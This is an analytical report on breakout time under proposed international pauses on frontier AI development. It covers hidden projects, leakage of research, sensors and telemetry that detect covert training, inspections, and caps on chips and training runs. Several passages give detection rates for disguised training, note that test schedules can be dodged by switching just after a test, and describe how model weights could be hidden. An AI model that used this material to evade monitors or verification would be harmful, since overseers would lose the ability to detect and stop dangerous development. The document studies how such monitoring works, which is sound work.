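This helps answer a reader who asked the AI Futures Project why a hidden project would need more than ten years to do one year of work. At full speed, the scenario's developers would have been about a year from superintelligence when the pause began. The AI Futures Project replied that the hidden project has too little compute. The square-root estimate gives 14 years for the scenario's hidden project, which would put superintelligence in 2044, the same year as in the branch. The match is partly luck, because the forecasters used a more detailed model and the square-root estimate leaves out everything the hidden project learns from others.

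The last column is less reassuring. If one company could have finished the work in a year, a hidden project of median size might need four to eight years, while the lawful projects in Plan A take ten. Astral Codex Ten's summary that a hidden project would need more than a decade therefore depends on assuming a small diversion or comparing the project with the whole world's research.

The delay also depends on when the deal starts. Plan A begins about a year before AI can fully automate coding. One of its forecasters considers hidden projects much more worrying if the deal begins after coding is fully automated, because they would have automated programmers from the start.

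All of this applies to capabilities beyond the existing frontier. If a 2025-scale training run can reach the capability, the hidden project's shortage of chips hardly matters, and preparation would probably take longer than training. A deal to delay superintelligence may therefore give years of warning before superintelligence but only months before a new cyber capability.

### How much knowledge would leak in?

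Plan A would make AI companies publish their training code and algorithms. Publication would let outsiders check whether the research was safe, but it would also help anyone working in secret. One of the scenario's authors has estimated how much of the world's progress a hidden project could use under this rule and two stricter ones.

Under total research transparency, outside researchers can read almost all the code and algorithms, while model weights and some of the data stay secret. Under filtered transparency, auditors work inside an isolated facility for a long period and send out redacted reports. Under algorithmic security, auditors can send out little more than an occasional yes-or-no signal.

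| Rule | Algorithms and data leaked | Weights leaked | Progress a hidden project could use | Safety-relevant information the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 10% | 38% | 90% |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 1% | 24% | 40% |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 0.1% | 7% | 0% |

The author assumes that half of all progress comes from algorithms and data and half from training compute. A hidden project gets the benefit of someone else's training compute only if it obtains the weights. So for total research transparency:

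0.5 × 67% + 0.5 × 10% ≈ 38%

(The author's own table labels the first column as the share "defended", but the totals come out right only if it is the share leaked.)

Every percentage in the table is a judgement, but the table is still useful for showing what the parties give up by choosing secrecy. Moving from total to filtered transparency cuts the usable progress by 14 points and the public's safety-relevant information by 50 points. Going on to algorithmic security cuts usable progress by another 17 points and leaves the public with none of that information. Governments would then have to trust a small group of auditors to notice any danger and write good rules, with nobody outside able to correct them.

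The split between algorithms and compute matters as much as the transparency rule. If only a fifth of progress came from algorithms and data, total transparency would leak 21% instead of 38%, which is less than filtered transparency leaks with an even split. This is a large part of why Plan A holds back algorithmic research and lets the chip stock grow. A hidden project can use published methods but not the chips in a guarded data centre. The drawback, which Gan's model describes, is that a larger chip stock makes an open breakout faster if the deal collapses.

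Leakage probably matters less than the number of hidden chips. If leaks simply reduce the work left to do, the project would have to produce 62% of the progress itself under total transparency and 93% under algorithmic security, the strictest rule, so it would take about 50% longer under the latter. The top of the diversion interval would give the project 14 times as many chips as the bottom, which would make its research almost four times as fast under Gan's square-root rule.

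Stolen weights could invalidate this comparison. If the 10% in the table is the chance that a frontier model is stolen, the 38% average combines two very different cases. The project would usually get published methods but no weights, and occasionally a finished model, with most of the lawful projects' progress. By the mid-2030s in Plan A, such a model would match top human experts. A project that stole one could immediately use it as research staff, and the estimate of more than a decade would no longer apply.

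A hidden project also needs people who can apply what is written down. MIRI has defended its draft treaty against the objection that countries would cheat by running hidden projects. A commenter in that discussion argues that few people know how to build frontier models and that most of them would face strong social pressure not to join an illegal effort. This argument works well for criminal groups but less well for governments, which could assign researchers they already employ and whose citizens might regard the work as patriotic.

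### What if a new method needs little compute?

All the estimates so far assume that frontier AI will continue to need enormous amounts of compute. One critic of Plan A in the AI Futures Project's discussion thinks researchers will probably find and publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, in which case counting chips would offer no protection. The critic would restrict what researchers may publish or teach, and cites the limits the United States has placed on military radar research since the Second World War.

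Another reader replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, so a small laboratory is unlikely to find such a method. Gundlach and colleagues found slower progress at small scale, which partly supports this.

Suppose a group has 16 H100s, which would have cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40% utilisation, the chips could do 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, so the group would need methods 2,500 times as efficient to match a 2025 frontier training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If efficiency improved at the small-scale rate of 1.5-fold a year, that would take 19 years. If it improved threefold a year, it would take seven.

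Trends can't rule out a sudden discovery. A human brain may need only about 10^15 operations a second, roughly what one H100 can do. If so, 1.5 million hidden chips could in principle run more than a million human-level minds. The brain estimate is very rough, and nobody knows how to write the program. But it suggests that the hidden project lacks the method more than the hardware, and it could get the method from a published paper.

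Plan A tries to slow algorithmic research by giving companies less reason to pay for discoveries that rivals could immediately copy, and by having regulators limit the most dangerous work. The reduced incentive may have little effect. In a podcast interview that a commenter quotes, one of the forecasters was persuaded that the chance to publish could attract researchers, and conceded that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation. Regulating the research would be hard. One reader imagined an Indian company publishing a harmless-looking paper about training data, and everyone copying it in the months before foreign officials worked out that it had made models smarter.

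Secrecy might not preserve the deal either. If Chinese and American officials were stationed in each other's laboratories but kept the results from the public, both governments would still learn of an efficient method, and each could run it secretly. The critic agreed, and gave a 95% chance of human extinction within three years of such a discovery, even if only those two governments had it. The critic sees the benefit of secrecy as delaying the discovery. Kokotajlo is open to stricter limits if the political will exists, but worries that restricting what researchers can say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

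Both sides could agree to measure the smallest amount of compute that can reproduce a given level of capability. A commenter proposed making this measurement the plan's main tripwire. If it fell much faster than expected, the parties would know that the estimate of more than a decade was out of date. However, the measurement would reflect only disclosed methods, so it would miss a discovery made inside the hidden project.

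### Would the chips last, and would a lead be worth anything?

A 14-year project would have to keep its hardware working throughout. One commenter believes most AI chips fail after about five years of use. If half failed every five years, 500,000 chips would fall to 250,000 after five years and about 72,000 after 14. The project would slow down while the world's lawful stock of chips grew. In Gan's model, by contrast, cheating gets quicker the longer a pause lasts.

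The five-year figure is an impression, and a project that ran its chips less hard might keep them longer but would move more slowly. It might also obtain replacements, but it would have to take them from a supply chain that both governments were watching. Another commenter expects uncounted compute to shrink also because leaders change and more insiders have the chance to talk. On balance, chip wear and leaks make a very slow project less plausible but do little to stop one that finishes in three or four years.

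The commenter who raised the issue of chip failure also doubts that better software alone would give a state much power. Unless a superintelligence could build decisive weapons in a basement, its owners would need factories, robots and more data centres, which rivals would see and could bomb. The commenter made this argument in support of a plan stricter than Plan A. The stricter plan would have governments destroy much of the existing chip stock and the machines that make more.

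Kokotajlo draws nearly the opposite conclusion about the two plans. He thinks a hidden project with 100,000 chips would gain little advantage under Plan A because everyone else would also have advanced AI. If the rest of the world had given up advanced chips, the same project might slowly improve its methods and be close to automating AI research by 2040, with nobody able to match it. The commenter replied that Plan A would leave huge clusters, a robot economy and drone armies that a smarter AI could take over.

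A hidden project gains more from a given AI when its rivals have none, but it can turn that AI into power faster when industry is already automated. Which effect matters more depends on the project's goal. A cyberattack needs no factories, and a pathogen needs a laboratory but not an industry, so the need for visible construction offers little protection against either. It offers more protection against a state that wants lasting military dominance.

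### The odds of a hidden project winning

One of the scenario's authors estimates a chance of around 20% that, under Plan A, a hidden project overtakes the deal or gets close enough to force the other parties to act. This is an overall personal judgement, not a result of the covert-project model. A co-author estimates a chance of about 50% that the deal breaks down or seriously weakens in its first ten years. The first author considers being overtaken by a hidden project about 1.3 times as bad as a breakdown, which is not enough to offset the difference in likelihood. On these estimates, governments should worry more about the deal failing in public than about secret cheating.

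The 20% chance that a hidden project succeeds or comes close is hard to reconcile with the estimate that one would take more than a decade. The 20% already accounts for the chance that nobody tries, which the author says may be high. If the chance of a serious attempt were 50%, 40% of attempts would have to succeed or come close. If it were 30%, two thirds would. Those rates are high for projects that should typically finish after the deal has served its purpose. The author may be allowing for larger diversions, stolen weights or an unexpected method, all of which would make a hidden project much faster than the one in the scenario.

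Readers also disagree about whether either government would try to cheat. One thinks leaders frightened enough to sign such a deal would be too frightened to cheat on it. Another replies that fear would only make them agree on a lower limit, and each would still gain by secretly going a little past it. The second argument fits the payoffs in Gan's game. The first could still hold for leaders who believed their own hidden AI was as likely to turn on them as on their rival.

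## What signs would reveal a switch, and how early?

The earliest signs of a switch, such as chip orders and staff moves, look like ordinary business. Clearer evidence mostly appears once training has begun, when a government may have only a few weeks left to stop the breakout.

The table lists the signs roughly in the order they would appear. It gives low, middle and high estimates of when each would appear for the company in the earlier worked example, which has a million H100-equivalents and decides to train a new base model. The estimates use the same assumptions as that example.

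| Sign | Who could see it | Days left before the end point | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip orders and construction | Chip makers, power companies, satellite analysts | About 7 to 15 months in the middle case, but only if the company needs a new site | Growing demand from customers |
| Staff moves and fewer publications | Colleagues, recruiters, intelligence agencies | 51, 169 or 370 | A new product, a security drive or commercial secrecy |
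| Existing clusters change use | Cloud owners, customers | Slightly more than 21, 79 or 190 | Maintenance or a permitted training run |
| Unusual training activity | Inspectors with meters or data from the chips | 21, 79 or 190 | A permitted training run |
| Test results near the threshold | The developer and its outside testers | At most 3, 21 or 90 if testing waits until training ends | Ordinary progress in a general-purpose model |

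If the company only has to train its current model further, it starts preparing 20, 93 or 233 days before the end point and starts training 6, 33 or 113 days before it. If training was the first sign they noticed, governments that need 90 days to respond would be too late in both middle cases.

### Before training starts

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, judge that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The main feature distinguishing a data centre from other buildings is its cooling equipment.

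On 10,000 chips, the illustrative run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take about four years. A site that satellites might miss is therefore too small to train a new frontier model, unless its owner links it with others. But it has far more chips than anyone needs to adapt an existing model. If a company already has enough chips, watching for construction gives no warning.

Staff moves could be the earliest sign of a switch at such a company. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people do work that matters to frontier AI. That is few enough for an intelligence agency to notice if a group of them changes jobs or goes quiet. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed a similar silence in Western journals, which had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin to urge work on a bomb.

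Silence is weaker evidence in AI because leading companies already keep many of their methods secret. Reorganisations are ambiguous too. When Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work in April 2026, an outsider who knew only that they had left their usual projects could not have told what they were working on instead. As AI systems do more of the research, a switch would also involve moving fewer people. Scher points out that AI systems are easy to copy and considerably harder to detect than human researchers.

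If a company changed how it uses its clusters, its customers might notice slower service, and the cloud company that owns the chips might notice the change directly. Agencies that monitor payments could also notice unusual chip rentals. But a company as large as OpenAI could probably complete the illustrative run without taking any chips from its customers. A change in cluster use is a more useful sign for a smaller developer, which would have to take chips from other work.

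### The same chips, code and people

Building a model that repairs software and building one that attacks it would take the same kind of chips, much of the same code and engineers with the same skills. To tell the two projects apart, an inspector would have to examine the training tasks or the resulting model, or talk to people who knew the plan.

Early research is hard to detect. Scher cites Barnett (2025), which analyzed the new methods behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and found that about half needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop, or around 10^21 FLOP in total, which eight H100s could do in under four days. Scher knows of no reliable way to find every cluster of that size.

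Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so a project trying to advance the frontier eventually has to run larger tests. These tests leave more evidence, but a follower that copies a proven method could skip most of them.

### What instruments can detect

During training, a chip processes data, calculates how to adjust the model's weights and updates them, whereas during inference it only processes data. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that the number of chips, whether they run steadily near peak speed and how they exchange results could identify a frontier training run. Several experiments in 2026 tested how well instruments can detect such differences between workloads.

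*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a detector that distinguishes training from other work using nine measurements that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip, and the detector was 98.2% accurate. Over five rounds, they then disguised training and improved the detector in response. It learned to recognise every disguise it had seen, but it caught only 43 to 87% of the hardest unfamiliar ones.

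Those readings also pass through software that the operator controls, so inspectors could rely on them only if the chips protected them against forgery. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a current sensor around the power cables of an H200, a more recent Nvidia chip. From five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work, they separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They also tried disguising the work in four ways. Their detector caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time and the fourth 48 to 88% of the time. Adding a rule aimed at the fourth raised its detection rate to at least 98%.

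The disguises reduced training speed by 28 to 69%. With that slowdown, the 46-day main run in the middle case would take 64 to 150 days. A sensor could therefore lengthen breakout time even if the operator fooled it, because fooling it takes extra computing.

The most recent experiment, reported in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), recorded the work that an operator had declared and flagged anything that looked different, instead of teaching software what hidden training looks like. The monitor caught all 188 complete episodes of training hidden within inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of innocent work. If the original recording is incomplete, or the operator interferes with it, the monitor may miss training while appearing to work normally. Inspectors can check the monitor by running some known training,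 but this does not expose every fault.

The two current-sensor experiments each used one chip, and Kimpson's model had only 168 million parameters. A site's power meter could cover thousands of chips. In a large training run, the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated using a meter to detect this rhythm in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026). Their method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1% of innocent five-minute periods. The strongest disguise they tried hid 73% of the five-minute periods, but the method still caught 87% of disguised runs within a day. That disguise required 93% more compute in small-scale training, which would stretch a 46-day run to 89 days.

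These results are promising for detecting large training runs, although the site-meter study used no measurements from an actual data centre. They are less useful for detecting the quickest kind of breakout. Reinforcement learning consists mostly of inference, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation. Even a perfect training detector would not reveal whether a company that is allowed to train models was doing permitted work.

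### Checking what operators declare

Most verification proposals therefore start with a declaration. In Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, operators report their large uses of compute, and inspectors have to establish four things:

- The declared work took place as described.
- The models, data and code follow the rules.
- The declarations account for all the computing at known sites.
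- No state has hidden sites large enough to matter.

An honest description of 90% of a cluster's work gives little reassurance if nobody knows what the other 10% was. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate that power readings alone place only a weak limit on hidden computing, but that strict additional checks, including re-running the declared work, could reduce it to about 6% of a machine's capacity.

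Whether 6% is acceptable depends on the end point. At a site with 100,000 chips, 6% is equivalent to 6,000 chips, which would need more than six years to complete a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. But at the earlier price of $4 per chip-hour, they would supply $1 million worth of fine-tuning in under two days. Compute accounting can therefore protect against the training of a new frontier model and still fail to detect the adaptation of an existing one.

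Inspectors can check declarations by re-running a random sample of jobs. Suppose a company gives false descriptions of 100 out of 10,000 equally large jobs, and re-running a job always exposes a false description. By re-running 3% of the jobs, inspectors would have a 95% chance of catching at least one false description (1 − 0.97^100). If only ten descriptions were false, the chance would be 26%. A long project would require more false descriptions than a short one, so sampling, too, is more likely to detect it.

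The re-runs would need a secure data centre that both sides trusted with their models and data. Re-running a 3% sample of the work from a million chips would take about 30,000 similar chips. Each re-run would also take time, so inspectors who collected samples once a month could discover a switch weeks after it began.

### What people could reveal

People involved in a breakout may know about it from the first day, before meters have any unusual activity to record. A whistleblower could also explain the project's purpose, which is the hardest thing to infer from monitoring chips. In the middle case of the worked example, a report on the first day would give 169 days of warning before the end point, compared with 79 days from a sensor that detected the main run as soon as it began.

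Scher lists 28 ways to support research limits, including several that other fields have already used. America's nuclear regulator has kept full-time inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978, and governments could place similar auditors inside AI companies. The US financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid over $2 billion since 2010. Scher also suggests asylum for whistleblowers and their families, which could matter more to someone inside a state's secret programme.

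These methods depend on somebody being willing to talk or unable to lie convincingly, so they might reveal nothing about a small project with loyal staff. Inspectors could also visit at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members request such visits to any facility in another member country, but none has ever done so, which suggests governments may be reluctant to demand a visit on weak evidence.

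### How ready are these methods?

Three major reports examined the options for verification in 2024 and 2025. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) concluded that governments could begin physical inspections immediately but that most other approaches needed years of research. Baker and colleagues thought methods involving staff could provide some assurance with little preparation, and that operators could probably get around technical methods until research had progressed substantially. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that rules on computing in data centres could not yet be verified but would be verifiable after five years of serious effort.

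| Method | What it could reveal | Readiness | Judgement from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections, chip counts and cameras | Undeclared chips at known sites | Immediate, if governments allow access | Scher and Thiergart |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | A project's existence and purpose | Needs little preparation, but effectiveness is uncertain | Baker and colleagues |
| Re-running samples of work | False declarations | Needs a secure data centre that both sides trust | Scher and Thiergart |
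| Power sensors and devices that record traffic between chips | Undeclared work at known sites | Needs more research, manufacturing and installation | Baker and colleagues |
| Security features inside chips | A detailed record of what the chips did | Needs more research and perhaps replacement chips | Baker and colleagues |

The reports broadly agree but are not fully independent. Scher also contributed to the Oxford report, and so did Miles Brundage, one of Baker's co-authors. Harack and colleagues assume that states will devote serious effort to the problem, which is not guaranteed.

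Sensors made the clearest progress in 2026, going from a proposal to working tests on single chips. Kimpson's study was, as far as he could find, the first to test a check based on an external sensor's recordings of declared work. Secure hardware has moved more slowly. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one kind of tamper-resistant device in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still described the wider framework for such devices as at an early design stage. A government that needed to verify an agreement at the end of 2026 would therefore have to rely mainly on inspectors, informants and intelligence agencies.

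### Why most alarms would be false

Even an accurate detector mostly flags innocent work if violations are rare. Rahman and Tajdari's detector caught 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. Suppose inspectors used it on 10,000 jobs that operators had declared as inference, ten of which were secretly training:

- 10 × 98.9% ≈ 10 correct alarms
- 9,990 × 3.06% ≈ 306 false alarms

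Only about one alarm in 32 would be correct. The detector would still be useful, because it would reduce the search from 10,000 jobs to 316. But no government could reasonably treat a single alarm as proof of a violation.

Checking the alarms uses up response time. If inspectors investigated ten a day, they would need about 32 days to check them all, and a real violation would wait 16 days on average. In the middle case, a company training a new base model has 79 days left when the main run begins. The average delay would reduce that to 63 days, and the longest to 47. If another 10,000 jobs arrived every week, inspectors would have to investigate 45 alarms a day to keep up.

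A second, independent test with the same accuracy would leave about ten correct alarms and nine false ones. Repeating the original test would help much less, since an innocent job that looked like training the first time will probably look like it again. A better second test would use a different kind of evidence, such as a re-run of the job or an interview with the engineers.

Inspectors can also wait for more readings before raising an alarm. With a 1% error rate in every five-minute period, the simulated site meter would produce about three false alarms a day at each site. When Kimpson and colleagues combined the readings over time, they got three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days. Against the strongest disguise, this method caught 44% of runs within an hour and 75% within six hours. Waiting a few hours is worthwhile to avoid nearly all the false alarms, but finding out what a suspicious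 run is for could take much longer.

False alarms also carry political risks. They could restart the race, and after dozens of mistaken accusations a government might be slow to believe a correct one. Matching the response to the strength of the evidence would reduce both risks. For instance, an alarm might justify a visit within two days, while restarting development would require confirmation from another source.

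### Test schedules as an early warning

A developer's own tests can warn of a dangerous capability before a model has it, provided that the developer tests often enough. The usual method is to set a warning score below the actual threshold. In the worst case, a model reaches the warning score just after one test and nobody learns of it until the next. The schedule is therefore safe only if:

interval between tests + time to assess the results + response time < time from the warning score to the threshold

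Suppose ordinary development would take a model from the warning score to the threshold in 270 days. If assessment takes 21 days and the response takes 90, tests have to be less than 159 days apart. Testing every three months would be enough, but every six months would not.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every three months. Anthropic aimed for a sixfold safety margin, wider than the testing interval, so that training could continue while staff assessed the results. In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. In October 2024 Anthropic kept the fourfold interval but changed the three-month interval to six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements.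 It has since rewritten its policy again, and it published risk reports in February and August 2026 in addition to assessing new models for release.

Spacing tests by compute can leave a long gap between them near the end of a training run. In a 46-day run that uses compute at a steady rate, a model has received a quarter of its compute after less than 12 days. If the developer tests it then and waits for a fourfold increase in compute, the next test comes when the run ends, more than 34 days later.

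Tests at fixed calendar intervals can also miss a breakout. If a company switches at a random time, a six-monthly test has about a 51% chance of falling within a 93-day breakout and an 11% chance of falling within a 20-day one. A company that wanted to avoid being tested during its breakout would switch just after a test, which would reduce both chances to zero.

More frequent tests would help less than these percentages suggest, because a model's scores do not change while staff are still preparing. In the middle case for a new base model, training begins 79 days before the end point, so even daily tests could not give 90 days' warning of the switch. A company planning to cheat might also withhold the new model from its testers. If outside testers had access, a rise in scores that the declared training could not explain would be evidence of hidden research. Scher includes such tests in his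 catalogue for this reason.

Regular testing can, however, show how close a company is to breaking out before it decides to switch. Governments that need 90 days to respond could set the warning score at a level where a company would still need more than 90 days to break out. A company that reached this score would have done nothing wrong, but the score would justify more inspectors, more frequent tests and a faster response plan.

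## Which limits and controls would lengthen breakout time?

Governments could lengthen breakout time by restricting chips, research or access to strong models, and the best choice depends on which actors they are worried about. A cap on training slows a group that has to hide, but it does little to slow a country that openly leaves an agreement and keeps its data centres, because that country's breakout time depends mainly on how many chips it still has.

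### Caps on training and on unmonitored chips

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans new training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither. The treaty allows continued use of existing models, even those trained with more compute than the cap, such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP).

The draft also forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth, together outside a monitored site. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the cap:

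10^24 ÷ (16 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 1.56 × 10^8 seconds ≈ 5 years

An H100 runs about twice as fast when it uses less precise, eight-bit numbers. At that speed and 50% utilisation, which Scher and colleagues assume when they estimate the cost of training runs, the five years would fall to two. The table uses the slower speed.

| Task | Compute | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues' attempt to restore filtered knowledge | 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP | about half an hour |
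| A run at the approval threshold | 10^22 FLOP | 18 days |
| $1 million of fine-tuning at $4 per chip-hour | 250,000 chip-hours | 1.8 years |
| A run at the cap | 10^24 FLOP | 5 years |
| The illustrative frontier run | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | about 2,500 years |

The 16-chip rule would therefore stop a small group from training a frontier model and would seriously delay an ambitious fine-tuning project, but it would not delay cheap fine-tuning at all. Under the rule, an unmonitored cluster could still take less than three weeks to finish a run that legally needs approval. Someone with $50 million could buy a hundred such clusters and link them over the internet. Together, the clusters would reach the cap in 18 days if efficiency stayed the same, although slow connections would lower it.

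To enforce these limits, governments have to find old chips as well as track new ones. Scher and colleagues point out that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, so old chips matter even if they are a shrinking share of the total. They also estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause including China might last a couple of years before somebody else did.

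If a country left the agreement openly, the cap would no longer restrain it, and a million chips in a formerly monitored data centre would pass 10^24 FLOP in about 42 minutes. Scher and colleagues discuss the objection that keeping chips makes breakout time too short. If governments decommissioned the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues still prefer to keep the chips because people could go on using today's AI, and they are optimistic that strong verification and a willingness to enforce the agreement would stop a violator in time. Enforcement would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could go as far as disrupting the violator's project.

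The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a US defence think tank, criticises both the American and the Chinese AI plans of July 2025 for treating AI as a weapon that can be counted and capped under arms control. It sees AI as a general-purpose technology in which countries compete over inputs such as compute, chip factories and talent. It also argues that China is behind in models and hardware and would gain if everyone else slowed down. The first argument is weaker against a compute cap than it seems, because compute is one of those inputs and inspectors can count chips. The second is harder to answer. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up the American lead, but think the alternative is worse.

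### How better methods erode a cap

A FLOP cap restricts only compute, and Finke notes that AI would keep improving under such a cap through better data and algorithms.

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate it would fall 27-fold in three years, and a training run at the cap would then produce a model that takes 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP with today's methods. To keep capability from rising, governments would have to lower the cap to 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP and the limit on unmonitored chips to less than one H100.

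Other estimates, some of which came up earlier in connection with automated research, run from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year.

| Yearly improvement | Where the estimate comes from | Improvement after three years | Time for 16 H100s to match today's 10^24 run, after three years | Years until a run at the cap matches today's 5 × 10^26 run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, small scale | 3.4-fold | 18 months | 15 |
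| 2.5-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, frontier scale | 16-fold | 4 months | 7 |
| 3-fold | Scher and colleagues, from Ho and colleagues (2024) | 27-fold | 2 months | 6 |
| 10-fold | The highest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list | 1,000-fold | 2 days | 3 |

If Gundlach and colleagues are right that small projects gain less from new methods, the 16-chip rule should weaken less than the cap as methods improve. But all these rates come from years when chip supplies were growing, and a cap would give researchers more reason to save compute.

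An agreement could lower its cap on a schedule. If the cap fell threefold each year, it would reach 10^22 FLOP in just over four years. It would then prohibit a training run of 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which O'Brien and colleagues needed for one of the models in their safety experiment. A schedule also can't account for sudden drops in the compute needed to train a model. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut that compute by a factor of about 7.2, according to an estimate cited by Scher and colleagues. Ordinary progress would take nearly two years to achieve the same reduction.

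### Limits on research

For this reason, the draft also bans research that advances towards superintelligence or would undermine verification. Scher and colleagues say such bans are normally a bad idea but think this one is unavoidable. They worry about gradual improvements and sudden jumps, and also about approaches other than deep learning, because these might need so little compute that counting chips would be useless. They want the ban to be narrow, with explicit exceptions for applications such as self-driving cars.

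Inspectors could enforce part of the ban by checking the medium-sized training runs that the agreement allows. These runs would have to use approved methods, perhaps from a published list, so an unfamiliar method would be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research.

A research ban lengthens breakout time mainly by preventing an actor from preparing before it decides to break out. In the middle case of the worked example, preparation takes 90 of the 169 days needed to train a new base model. If years without practice doubled the preparation, the total would rise to 259 days. (The doubling is a guess. Skills would fade slowly at first, and a state could keep a small team in practice secretly.)

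Under Plan A, companies may study and publish new algorithms, and an international consortium decides which are too dangerous to use. Forethought objects that this builds up a stock of known but forbidden methods, which a violator could adopt almost immediately.

### Protecting and deleting models

Good security for model weights lengthens breakout time for everyone except the company that owns them, because a thief who gets the weights can skip the training. Limits on training can't provide this delay once a dangerous model exists. Scher and colleagues therefore want training to stop before it produces a model that could cause a catastrophe merely by running. After that point, governments would also have to control inference, which is more intrusive. By OpenAI's own assessment of Astra, developers have already passed that point for some serious cyberattacks. An agreement signed now would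 therefore have to restrict who can use existing models, whatever it did about new ones.

In September 2026 one pause advocate went further and proposed destroying at least the weights of GPT-6 and of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. Everybody would then have to start from a less capable model, and followers would lose the chance to train on the deleted models' output. But they could still start from the best open-weight model, which is four to seven months behind the frontier on most of the measurements described earlier.

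The setback may be even smaller for the company that built the deleted model, because it still has its data, code and staff and knows that the method works. Repeating the illustrative training would take three weeks on a million chips, but 2.8 years on 20,000. Deletion would therefore cause a much longer delay if governments also took away most of the chips.

Deletion of a model is also nearly impossible to verify. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory, so a hidden copy could run on a cluster small enough to escape monitoring under the draft treaty. Inspectors could confirm that a large data centre no longer ran the model, and rewards for whistleblowers might expose some copies. But anyone tempted to keep a copy would have plenty of warning, because negotiations over the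 deletion would probably take months. A cautious estimate of breakout time should therefore assume that the former owner still has the model.

### A target of two to three years

The same advocate would use breakout time to decide what to allow during a pause. Governments would choose models and chip limits so that a skilled, well-funded team would need at least two to three years to reach a dangerous capability, meaning either AI that improves itself with no human help or AI that enables a biological attack on people.

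The margin should leave slow institutions at least one year to react, even if the estimate is badly wrong. The advocate's examples involve estimates that are three times too long, such as an estimate of three years when the actual time is one. With an error of that size, the lower target of two years leaves only eight months, so the proposal's reasoning supports a target of three years.

The worked example gives a rough check on that factor of three. The middle estimate for training a new base model was 169 days, and a reasonable low end was 51 to 99 days, so the middle estimate is 1.7 to 3.3 times as long. If breakout time were overestimated by the same factor, a three-year target would leave 11 to 21 months and a two-year target would leave 7 to 14. A three-year target is therefore about right to guarantee one year, if the analyst has listed every route. An overlooked route could cause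 a much larger error.

The next table shows how few chips an actor could keep. It uses the illustrative programme again, including its 90 days of preparation.

| H100-equivalents left | Training time | Total breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 21 days | 111 days |
| 100,000 | 203 days | 293 days |
| 32,000 | 633 days | 2 years |
| 20,000 | 1,013 days | 3 years |

To meet the target, OpenAI would have to give up more than 98% of the chips it was using in December 2025. Even that cut might stop being enough, because the remaining 20,000 chips would finish the run in 14 months if better methods reduced the compute needed to a third. The result depends heavily on the size of the run, which nobody knows for any real end point. If an end point needed ten times the compute, the company could keep ten times the chips.

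The proposal's other figures also suggest that deletion alone would fall short. It estimates that AI is one to two years from fully improving itself at the current pace, and that open-weight models are six to eight months behind. Deleting every closed model would then give about 18 to 32 months, which only partly overlaps with the target. The biological end point is harder still, because OpenAI already treats Astra as able to help a novice make a known weapon. If the definition includes known pathogens, some permitted models may have to be deleted before there is any breakout time to protect.

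The limits would also change over time. Suppose the agreement permits Model 8, which is 20% more powerful than Model 7, and somebody leaks a method that makes algorithms 20% more efficient. The overseers might then order the deletion of Model 8 and allow only Model 7. If someone released an open model above the permitted level, they would cut the number of chips that anyone may hold. Tightening the limits is sensible because fixed ones become less effective as algorithms and open models improve, but each change would hurt companies that had built products on the permitted model, and they would dispute the estimate behind it, which nobody can check very well.

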